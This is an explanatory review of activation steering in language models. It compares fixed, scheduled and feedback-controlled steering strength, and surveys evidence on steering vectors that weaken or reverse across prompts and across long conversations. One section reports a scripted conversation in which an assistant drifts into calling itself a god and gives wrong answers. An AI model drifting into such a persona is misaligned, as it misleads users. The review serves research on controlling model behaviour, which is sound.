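# Fixed, scheduled and feedback-controlled activation steering in language models

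## Activation steering and the ways to set its strength

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. Usually, an operator finds a direction in the model's internal space, such as one that separates polite text from rude text, and adds a step in that direction to the internal state as the model generates each word. Researchers have used the technique to shift sentiment, toxicity, truthfulness and style. Most of them choose the step size once, by trying a range of sizes on some examples, and then keep it fixed.

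More recent work adjusts the steering strength according to the model's current state, using methods from control engineering. Whether this works better than a well-chosen constant depends a lot on how a language model computes.

### From tokens to activations

Most language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) divides their text generation into five steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, a list of values, often more than a thousand. A stack of layers transforms these vectors. A final projection turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

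Steering takes place in the third step. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is an activation. Each layer applies two operations to it: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither operation replaces the activation. Both add their result to it, as in the equations that Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give for layer ℓ and token i:

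h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ at layer ℓ+1 = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and the model uses the accumulated sum to choose its next token. Editing the stream therefore changes the model's behaviour, as explained in *VIAS* (2026), which presents a method for steering towards several values at once.

Attention lets earlier tokens influence later ones. From each activation, the model computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far to weight each token, then takes the weighted average of their values. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values never change once computed, and the model can store them for each layer in the key–value cache. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering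 with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a "prefill" phase that fills the cache from the prompt, after which each new token adds its own key and value. Earlier internal states can affect later ones only through this cache and the text itself. The context state, meaning the model's activations at a given moment, therefore depends on everything that came before.

### Building a steering vector and adding it

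The commonest recipe for a steering vector is the difference in means. The operator runs the model on examples with a trait and on examples without it, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe this as the standard method. Steering then adds the vector v to the activation h, multiplied by a strength α:

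h' = h + αv

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two polite sentences have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average to (4, 5). Two rude sentences have activations (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is the polite average minus the rude average, v = (3, 4), and its length is 5. A new sentence has activation h = (2, 1). At strength 0.5, the steered activation is (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (3.5, 3).

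We can measure how far an activation lies in the polite direction by dividing v by its length, which gives (0.6, 0.8), and taking the activation's dot product with the result. The rude average scores 1.4 and the polite average 6.4. A constant push adds 2.5 to the score wherever the sentence starts. It moves the new sentence from 2.0 to 4.5, still short of the polite average. Another sentence, with h = (5, 5), starts at 7.0 and ends at 9.5, further out than either polite example.

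All this assumes that the model represents politeness as a direction. Braun separates a weak form of this assumption (some traits are roughly directions) from a strong form (nearly all are), and judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers. Even if a trait has a direction, it may not be at right angles to the directions of other traits, in which case steering towards one trait also changes others. This is one plausible reason that steering reduces fluency or task accuracy.

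### Four ways to set the strength

A control textbook from Pearson classifies controllers by the information they use to choose their actions. A system is open-loop if its controller uses no measurement of the output it controls, and closed-loop if the controller measures that output and feeds the result back. Home heating systems can be of either type, and both types have counterparts in activation steering.

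**Fixed steering** keeps the vector and the strength the same whatever the context state, like a heater running at constant power. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, builds a difference-in-means vector at layer 40 and adds it at every token position, which leaves half the network to process the steered activations. Some methods, such as the one in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026), multiply the added vector by the length of the current activation. This keeps the addition in proportion to the activation, but these methods still count as fixed steering because the activation's length does not measure the trait.

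A **schedule** changes the steering strength according to the token count only. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) proposes steering that starts strong and fades as the answer goes on. The paper calls this "adaptive", although the method measures nothing. Zhu and Zhu propose a more abrupt schedule, which steers for a few tokens, sometimes only one, starting at the end of the prompt, and then stops.

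**Scheduled steering** uses a preset rule to set the steering strength or select a direction, based on a quantity read from the context state, called the scheduling variable. The simplest such rule is a gate, which turns steering on, off or down. A boiler that follows the outdoor temperature works in a similar way. Pout (2017) describes the simplest version in *Evidence Gathering*, a report on heating controls for the UK government. A sensor on an outside wall measures the air temperature, and a preset curve converts the reading into a temperature for the water in the radiators. Because nothing measures the room temperature, a curve that does not suit the house leaves it too hot or too cold until somebody adjusts the curve, so installers have to tune it. Control engineers call the general technique gain scheduling, and its use is subject to conditions.

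*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens a model's reasoning by adding one fixed vector at paragraph breaks, once the model has written 256 tokens. The method is hard to classify because its trigger depends on more than the token count but doesn't use the activations. It is closer to scheduled steering than to feedback control, since a paragraph break doesn't indicate whether the vector is needed there.

**Feedback steering** works like a heater with a thermostat, which measures the room's temperature, compares it with a target (the setpoint) and acts on the gap. In the two-number example, let the setpoint be the polite average, 6.4. The sentence at 2.0 has a gap of 4.4, so the controller applies a strength of 0.88. The sentence at 7.0 has a gap of −0.6, so the controller pulls it back slightly, with a strength of −0.12. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal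 Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) defines the error the same way, as target minus measured score, and a controller then uses that error to compute its response.

The setpoint can also change during generation. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers the description of a storm whose target force rises and falls on the Beaufort wind scale as the text proceeds. When a probe (a simple classifier that reads a feature from activations) guided the steering, the average error was 0.046, compared with 0.12 for steering at a fixed strength and 0.25 for prompting alone. The same probe also measured the error, which biases the comparison in the method's favor. An artist's ratings of the passages are more reassuring, since they correlated with the intended wind force at 0.88 under adaptive steering and 0.29 under prompting.

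According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, feedback provides robustness when a system changes unexpectedly, but it can also cause instability and feed sensor noise into the system. Ordinary thermostats show a mild form of instability. Pout gives the typical swing around the setpoint as 1 to 1.5 °C for electronic models and about 3 °C for mechanical ones.

The practical way to classify a steering method is by what its strength depends on while the model is running, because the labels in the literature are not a reliable guide. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue that popular steering methods already amount to proportional controllers, which push in proportion to the error. Skifstad and colleagues reply that Nguyen and colleagues' controller computes its signals in advance and is in effect open-loop.

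### Three clocks

The context state shifts along three clocks, and a controller may run on any of them.

Steering can be updated as often as once per layer, within the single forward pass that produces one token. An intervention at layer 20 changes the residual stream, and therefore the input to every later layer. Skifstad and colleagues treat the layer number as their time variable. Their controller measures the last token's activation at one layer, adjusts it, and measures again at the next, until the model outputs the token.

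The second timescale runs token by token within an answer. A push at one token can affect later tokens in two ways. The keys and values above the steered layer are computed from the altered stream and stay in the cache, where later tokens attend to them even if steering has stopped. The push may also change which word the model writes, and that word then becomes part of the context. Zhu and Zhu identify both routes but leave open which is responsible for the effect. Fixed steering adds a new push at every token on top of the lasting effects of earlier ones, and Belitsky and colleagues warn that small changes can compound into "oversteering". They instead edit the cached keys and values once, just after the prompt.

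The slowest timescale is one turn of a conversation. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a conversation as one long token history that user messages and tool results join as they arrive. The paper describes this for its own variant of the architecture, but it also holds for ordinary transformers. The cache grows with the history, as *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) notes, and editing an early message invalidates everything cached after that point. Unlike the faster timescales, this one brings in text from outside the model, such as a user's change of subject, which nothing done during the previous answer can prepare for.

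A service that saves only the text of a conversation has to run that text through the model again to rebuild the cache. If steering is off during this run, the new cache lacks the earlier steered activations, so two deployments with identical transcripts can be in different context states.

Evidence that a controller works on one timescale does not necessarily apply to another. For example, a controller that holds a feature steady across layers but resets at each token may do nothing to stop a slow drift over twenty turns.

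### The argument for state-dependent steering

The case for letting the strength depend on the context state needs four premises:

1. A fixed vector's effect varies with the context state.
2. Something measurable predicts the variation.
3. The measurement stays valid as the context changes and while steering is on.
4. The result beats simple fixed steering at equal capability cost.

Lu and colleagues point out that the same vector can be used in many contexts, but that its effect on the output depends on the hidden state it is added to and on the computation that follows. In practice, as *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) notes, one global strength risks doing too little to some inputs while reducing others to repetitive or unfinished text.

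*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) states a proposition about when a constant steering strength fails in diffusion language models, which refine a passage over several steps instead of writing it left to right. Each example needs a minimum strength to reach the setpoint, and above a maximum strength the text stops being coherent. If any example needs more than the maximum, no constant works for all of them. Suppose three examples need 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and coherence fails above 0.7. No constant works, because the third example can't reach the setpoint while the text stays coherent. If the third needed only 0.6, a constant 0.6 would bring all three to the setpoint, provided that overshooting did no harm. Variation between examples therefore rules out a constant only if it is large compared with the range of strengths that steer the text without making it incoherent.

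Even large variation is of no use to a controller if nothing in the model's state reveals it in time. The second premise is therefore that some signal does reveal it, though the requirement differs slightly between designs. A scheduling variable has to predict how strongly the vector will act, while a feedback signal has to track the behaviour itself. A timetable requires only that the variation follow the token count, so it is a simpler alternative that complicates the case for both.

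The third premise is needed because steering can change the measurements used to judge it without changing the text. In the two-number example, a push of 0.5 raises the politeness score by 2.5 through arithmetic alone, whether or not the next sentence is more polite. A probe that points in nearly the same direction as the steering vector will likewise register success even if the output hasn't changed. The probe must also keep measuring the same property when the conversation moves to subjects that its training examples didn't cover.

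The fourth premise does not follow from the other three, since a controller with a good sensor can still overreact or act too late. Testing it also requires a fair comparison. Stronger steering often produces more of the trait but worse text, so a method can look better merely because it steers harder. Zhu and Zhu address this by plotting control of the behaviour against accuracy on unrelated exam questions, over a range of strengths and durations. A feedback controller has a probe, a setpoint and a gain that somebody has to tune, and the constant strength it is compared with should get the same amount of tuning.

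## Why one steering vector affects different inputs differently

The first premise, that a fixed vector's effect varies with the context state, is easiest to check on single prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure this variation prompt by prompt. Earlier papers mostly reported averages, which can show the intended effect even when a vector has the opposite effect on many prompts.

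### Measuring the effect on each prompt

Tan and colleagues used two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most each about a single trait or opinion. In the dataset on short-sightedness, for example, a question might offer the model $10 now or $100 in a week. The researchers built a difference-in-means vector for each dataset and added it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its answer.

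They scored the effect with logits, the raw scores a model gives every token before turning them into probabilities. For each prompt, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the trait. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of that line is the prompt's steerability. If the logit difference climbs steadily from −1 at strength −1 to 3 at strength 1, the slope is 2. A slope of zero means the vector does nothing, and a negative slope is an effect reversal.

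The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the prompts. In others, the median slope was so low that Tan and colleagues called the behavior unsteerable. The prompts in datasets with low medians often formed two separate clusters, and sometimes one of these clusters had negative slopes.

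A negative slope means that the preferred answer became less likely relative to the alternative, but the model may still have given the same answer as before.

Some of the variation came from whether the trait's answer was labelled A or B. Suppose one unit of steering raises the score of the trait's answer by 1 and also raises the score of whichever answer is labelled B by 1.5. The slope is then 2.5 when the trait's answer is B, but −0.5 when it is A. This would produce two clusters of slopes, one of them reversed, even if the model treated the trait identically in every prompt.

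Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind between A and B and between "Yes" and "No", even though they had balanced the options in the training data. The favored letter varied across datasets. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

The variation due to option order is weak evidence about ordinary use, since a chatbot writing free text has no lettered options to choose between. Format can also distort comparisons between behaviors. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tried to predict steerability across concepts whose prompts differed in format and number of answers, and found no significant correlation (0.18). The paper then built 25 sets of questions with matching formats to remove the problem. The unexplained variation is therefore better evidence for the first premise than the overall rate of reversals.

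Tan and colleagues also added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average. They transferred best between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because operators often steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

### What predicts a reliable vector

Steerability depends more on the behavior than on the model. Tan and colleagues found that steerability across datasets had a rank correlation of 0.77 between their two models, which differed in size and training. Braun looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vectors, using 36 of these datasets and one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it at strength 1 on 500 other prompts. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all prompts,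 ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset.

Two geometric properties predicted which datasets would do well. One is directional agreement. Each training pair gives its own difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) The other property is separability, or how little the two groups of activations overlap along the steering direction:

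d′ = |mean with trait − mean without trait| / √(average of the two variances)

Both measures correlated significantly with larger effects and fewer reversals. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested similar measures on six newer models and 38 datasets. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, compared with 0.63 to 0.82 for directional agreement. Pooled across models, the signal-to-noise correlation was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance in steerability.

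Bhattarai and Alhanai tested why the ratio works by generating artificial activations in which they knew the trait's true direction. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means recovered that direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other simultaneously active features. This suggests that many unreliable vectors are poor estimates of the trait's direction.

An operator can compute these measures from the training examples before deployment and use them to discard a bad vector. Each measure describes a whole dataset at one layer, so it has the same value for every prompt and can't serve as a scheduling variable for adjusting the strength from prompt to prompt.

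Braun lists several reasons why a vector might fail:

- The strength may be wrong for the sample, if some prompts need a much larger push than others.
- The trait's direction may be entangled with those of other features. A large push may also produce activations unlike any that the later layers met in training.
- The change from "without the trait" to "with the trait" may be too complex for one added vector to reproduce.
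- The geometry may differ between contexts, so that a direction learned on one kind of text doesn't suit another.

Braun concludes that inconsistent direction matters most, based on the lengths of the individual difference vectors. The relative spread of these lengths was similar in all datasets, but it should have been larger in those that steer badly if strength were the problem. The vectors in the badly steering datasets did cancel more when averaged. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. When the individual lengths are similar, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is roughly one divided by this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the best datasets and less than 0.25 for the worst.

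The evidence on direction is good, but the case against using one fixed strength is weaker. The length of a training difference measures how far apart two activations are after the model reads opposite answers, while the steering strength a new prompt needs also depends on where its activation starts and how the later layers respond.

Another of Braun's experiments suggests that steering failures depend on the combination of vector and prompt, so a prompt that responds badly to one vector may respond well to another for the same behavior. Braun built vectors for the same behavior from seven styles of training prompt, for instance with and without worked examples. The vectors' directions differed greatly, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they performed about equally well on average. Their effects on individual prompts matched much less consistently, and were negatively correlated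 for some pairs of styles.

### What happens as the strength grows

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze the effect of α mathematically. They study a simplified language model that turns each context into a vector and projects that vector to token scores, with no layers in between. They treat a concept as a set of tokens and assume the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

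Under these assumptions, the effect of a difference-in-means vector on a token z depends on one number, M(z). This is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after contexts without it. Steering at strength α multiplies each token's original probability by a factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

steered p(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(α M(z))

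As steering gets stronger, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average also rises, because steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M. Most tokens therefore gain probability at first and then lose it. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower steering strength than those inside it, and only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability.

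The peak comes at a different steering strength in each context. Suppose a model is choosing between "fine", "glad" and "ecstatic", and each unit of strength multiplies the odds of "glad" against "fine" by 10 and the odds of "ecstatic" against "fine" by 100. The table shows the probabilities in a tax letter, where joyful words are rare, and in a birthday card, where they are common.

| Context | Strength | "fine" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
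|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax letter | 0 | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Tax letter | 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Tax letter | 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Birthday card | 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Birthday card | 1 | 8% | 77% | 16% |
| Birthday card | 2 | 0.3% | 33% | 67% |

Strength 1 suits the card, but "fine" is still 90% likely in the letter. Strength 2 makes a joyful word likely in the letter, but in the card the probability of "glad" is well past its peak and "ecstatic" is the most likely word. A model that keeps repeating the same extreme word soon produces bad text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also conclude from their theorem that α should adapt to the prompt.

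The probability of the target concept as a whole always rises with α, along an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The same increase in α can therefore barely change the probability for one prompt and raise it a lot for another, depending on where each prompt starts on the curve.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the damage with cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. For small α, the increase is

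ΔCE ≈ ½ α² × Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength thus roughly quadruples the damage. At very large strengths the damage levels off in real transformers, for an unflattering reason. The network rescales its activations before the final projection, so a huge push drowns out everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

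Experiments on eleven language models broadly matched these predictions. Token probabilities rose and fell, and cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped. In the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

This theory explains why different prompts need different strengths, but not why a vector that works on one prompt can have the opposite effect on another. In the simplified model, a given strength changes the logit difference between two tokens by the same amount in every context. If real models worked this way, all of Tan and colleagues' prompts with the same pair of answers would have had the same slope, and so the same direction of effect. To explain the reversals, we have to consider the layers between the steered activation and the output, which the theory leaves out.

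### The best direction changes with the context

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, asked which direction would promote a concept most effectively in each context. They represented each of 50 concepts by a set of tokens and measured its expression as the total probability of those tokens. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at five depths in each.

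The calculation starts from the Jacobian, J, a matrix of sensitivities. It gives the change in every output logit for a tiny change in each entry of the activation. A small push v therefore changes the logits by approximately Jv. J depends on the activation, so it differs from one context to the next. (A feedback controller that works across layers faces a related question, whether the Jacobians between layers stay similar from prompt to prompt.)

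Shafran and Geva then solved a regression problem. They looked for the v whose logit changes best match a simple target pattern, with 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others, giving more weight to tokens that are already likely. The solution is

v* ∝ (JᵀFJ + λI)⁻¹ JᵀF r

Here r is the target pattern. F is a matrix, built from the current token probabilities, that converts small logit changes into probability changes. The small penalty term λI keeps the solution from relying on directions that barely affect the output.

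For each concept, the best steering direction, v*, was computed separately in eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles. They became more alike in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

Vectors that point in different directions might still have the same effect on the output, so Shafran and Geva also ran a transfer test. They took the best direction from one context, applied it in another, and measured the correlation between the logit changes it caused and the target pattern. They then divided this by the correlation for the second context's own best direction. This ratio averaged below 10% in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

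This is strong evidence that context matters, but it doesn't mean that a fixed vector keeps only 10–40% of its effect on behavior. The figure comes from comparing correlations for very small pushes, using a direction fitted to a single context, whereas a difference in means averages over many contexts. If many directions all have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with one another, their average has a similarity of about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with each of them. A fixed vector can therefore be partly effective in every context, provided that the contexts share a component.

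### Wrong strength and wrong direction

Shafran and Geva also split the effect of a small push into three factors:

change in concept probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

**Capacity** is how much the push changes the output, whether or not the change is intended. **Responsiveness** is how much room the context leaves for the concept. It is low when the concept's tokens are either very unlikely or already almost certain. **Alignment** is the same correlation as in the transfer test.

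Alignment can be negative, but capacity and responsiveness can't, because they are standard deviations. This separates two kinds of error fairly cleanly. When alignment is good but capacity or responsiveness is low, the push is in the right direction but too weak, and a larger α may help. When alignment is zero or negative, the push is in the wrong direction.

In the two-number politeness example, the steering vector was (3, 4). In one context, the output becomes more polite when the activation moves along (0.3, 0.4). The dot product with the steering vector is 2.5, so steering makes the output more polite. In a second context, the helpful direction is the same but ten times weaker, (0.03, 0.04). The dot product falls to 0.25, and a strength ten times larger makes up for it if the text stays coherent. In a third context, the helpful direction is (0.4, −0.3) and the dot product is zero, so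 to a first approximation no strength makes the output more polite. In a fourth, the helpful direction is (0.2, −0.4) and the dot product is −1, so a stronger push makes the output ruder.

Both kinds of error occur with real prompts. Shafran and Geva steered each concept with its difference-in-means vector on 16,000 passages of web text, then compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the vector could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. This reversal can happen on a single prompt, and it can also begin partway through a conversation.

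A schedule that changes only the strength can correct the first kind of error, within limits. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5% for that context. A concept with almost no support in the context may therefore need steering so strong that it ruins the text. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of such prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logits, but the answers often became incoherent or off-topic.

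When a vector's direction is wrong for an input, such a schedule can usually only limit the harm. If a controller can detect that a vector is about to backfire, it can turn the steering off. It could also reverse the sign, but only if it could detect that the alignment was clearly negative, and this wouldn't help where the alignment is close to zero. Fixing the error requires a different vector, either chosen from a set or computed for the context. Braun's results with seven prompt styles give some reason to think that choosing could work, since vectors for the same behavior often failed on different prompts. Computing v* for each context takes more computation, because it requires derivatives through all the remaining layers.

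Another option is to find a better fixed vector. Shafran and Geva trained probes for each concept and restricted them to directions with high average capacity across many contexts. These directions steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model. But they often did no better than the plain difference in means, which already had more capacity than the ordinary probes. Some of the apparent need for state-dependent steering may therefore come from starting with a poor vector, so a controller should have to beat the best fixed vector available.

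## How a steering vector's effect changes over a conversation

The experiments so far tested each prompt on its own. In a conversation, every answer also depends on the messages before it, so a steering strength that suits the first message may not suit the twentieth. The trait may fade or even reverse, or it may persist while the text degenerates. A fading trait may need stronger steering, but degenerating text usually needs weaker steering.

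### A factuality direction that flips

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a "factuality" direction through several conversations in Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model. To find the direction, they used generic yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer. They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then trained a logistic regression, which scores each activation with a weighted sum, to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and used its weights as the direction.

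They summarized the results in a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

Suppose that for the question about sound in space, "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2. The question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 instead, and the classifier rates the wrong answer as more factual. A shift that both answers share cancels out. If both scores fell by 4, the question would still add 5, even though the classifier would reject both answers.

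Lampinen and colleagues first tested the factuality direction on a short prompt that declared it opposite day and then gave two examples of wrong answers. The margin on new questions shrank after the declaration and turned negative after the examples. An ethics direction built the same way also flipped. One explanation is that the classifier had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day prompts among the training examples, so that it had to identify the true answer even when the prompt called for the false one. They used this more robust direction in the main experiments.

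They then fed the model two prewritten conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, which came from earlier research, the assistant discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. At successive points in each conversation, they tested the generic questions again, along with questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

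The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. For questions on the topic, it turned negative in both conversations. The model's answers changed too, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| Questions | Empty context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
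| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra questions are better evidence than the questions about whether a model is conscious, because their answers are less open to dispute. The damage also spread somewhat beyond the immediate topic. Answers to the identity questions got worse after the chakras conversation, perhaps because the assistant had just called itself a god.

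The margin also flipped when the researchers talked with Gemma live about consciousness, so replaying a script isn't the cause. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the assistant criticizes its earlier replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, but not above zero.

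Explicit fiction had much less effect. After the assistant wrote a science-fiction story at the user's request, the margin hardly moved if the story was about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more if it was about a conscious language model. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B version showed little change. It isn't clear whether the difference is due to size itself or to the small model's weaker handling of long contexts.

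Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the assistant is playing, which fits both the swings in the argument and the weak effect of stories. Alternatively, the direction may still partly measure what the assistant would say, because training on opposite-day prompts rules out only one of the ways that true answers can differ from expected ones. On either account, a feedback controller that relied on this direction could steer the model in the wrong direction.

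Some probes weaken over a conversation without reversing. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models over ten turns. From turn 2 onwards, all 32 combinations of probe and model still separated conversations whose instructions called for a high level of the state from those whose instructions called for a low one, and 31 of the differences were significant. After turn 1, the average separation fell from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations for interest and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity. Lampinen and colleagues' results may differ because both of their scripts have the assistant contradict the answers it would normally give.

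### Steering after the same conversations

The margin measures where activations lie but not the effect of moving them, which Lampinen and colleagues tested separately. They steered with a different direction because the factuality direction comes from a token at which the model has already answered. They fitted the new direction at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes".

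In an empty context, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to every question, as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No" to the same questions. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was about the same as in an empty context.

This supports the first premise more directly than the reversals that Tan and colleagues found across prompts, because the vector and the questions stay the same and only the preceding conversation differs. Accumulated steering can't have caused the reversal, because the conversation was prewritten. One reversal in two conversations shows that reversals happen, but it is too little evidence to estimate how common they are. The test also measured a general bias towards "Yes", so we can't use it to determine whether steering would make answers more or less truthful.

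The consistent result is almost as much of a problem for an operator as the reversal, because someone who tested the vector only on the long conversation about consciousness would have concluded that it was safe to use in long conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and a narrow range of concepts, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. They acknowledge that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. They also acknowledge that their steering test doesn't establish that the original factuality direction affects behavior, because it used activations from a different token, and that they haven't found the mechanism behind the changes. In Shafran and Geva's terms, the chakras conversation made the vector's alignment negative, but this describes the reversal without explaining it.

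### Context as evidence

A conversation can also weaken a steering vector's effect without reversing it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose a formula for this case in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked each model whether it would say statements that did or didn't fit a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Before each test question, they placed 0 to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. They steered the model with a difference-in-means vector for the persona, at strengths from −10 to 10.

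The formula treats the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should answer as the persona or that it shouldn't. Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. Each example in the context adds evidence for the persona, though later examples add less than earlier ones. Steering adds a further amount in proportion to its strength, provided that the persona corresponds to a direction. With α as the steering strength and N as the number of examples, this gives

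log odds of the persona = aα + b + γNᵏ

b is the log odds with no steering and no examples, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and k (between 0 and 1) determine how quickly the evidence adds up. Bigelow and colleagues write m for the strength and 1 − α for the exponent. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), which is an S-shaped curve, so a persona can seem absent for many examples and then quickly come to dominate the answers.

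Suppose an operator wants to keep a model from adopting a persona while the conversation keeps supplying examples of it. With the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the log odds of an answer that fits the persona are 2α − 4 + √N. The table shows the probability of such an answer and the steering strength needed to hold that probability at its starting value of 1.8%.

| Examples in context | No steering | Constant strength −1 | Strength needed to stay at 1.8% |
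|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 4 | 12% | 1.8% | −1 |
| 16 | 50% | 12% | −2 |
| 36 | 88% | 50% | −3 |
| 64 | 98% | 88% | −4 |

With a constant steering strength of −1, the probability reaches 50% after 36 examples instead of 16. The steering always lowers the log odds by 2, but it lowers the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples and by 38 points with 16 or 36.

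The operator can't keep raising the strength indefinitely. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that the log odds changed linearly with strength up to about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. At much larger strengths, the answers moved towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", even with many examples in the context. If the limit in the invented example were 3, the operator would reach it at 36 examples.

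Within the linear range, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's measured probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The formula did about as well on Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more likely choice (correlation 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B). In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

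This success doesn't conflict with the reversal after the chakras conversation, but the formula can't explain that reversal. It assumes that one unit of steering has the same effect, a, in every context, so the effect can't change sign. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over many random sets of examples, which could hide individual contexts where steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

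The formula is a reason to vary the steering strength, though not necessarily to measure anything. In these experiments, evidence accumulates at a steady rate and always favors the persona, so a preset schedule could match it. In real conversations, evidence comes irregularly, both for and against the persona, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much has accumulated. A controller would then need a measurement that tracks the log odds.

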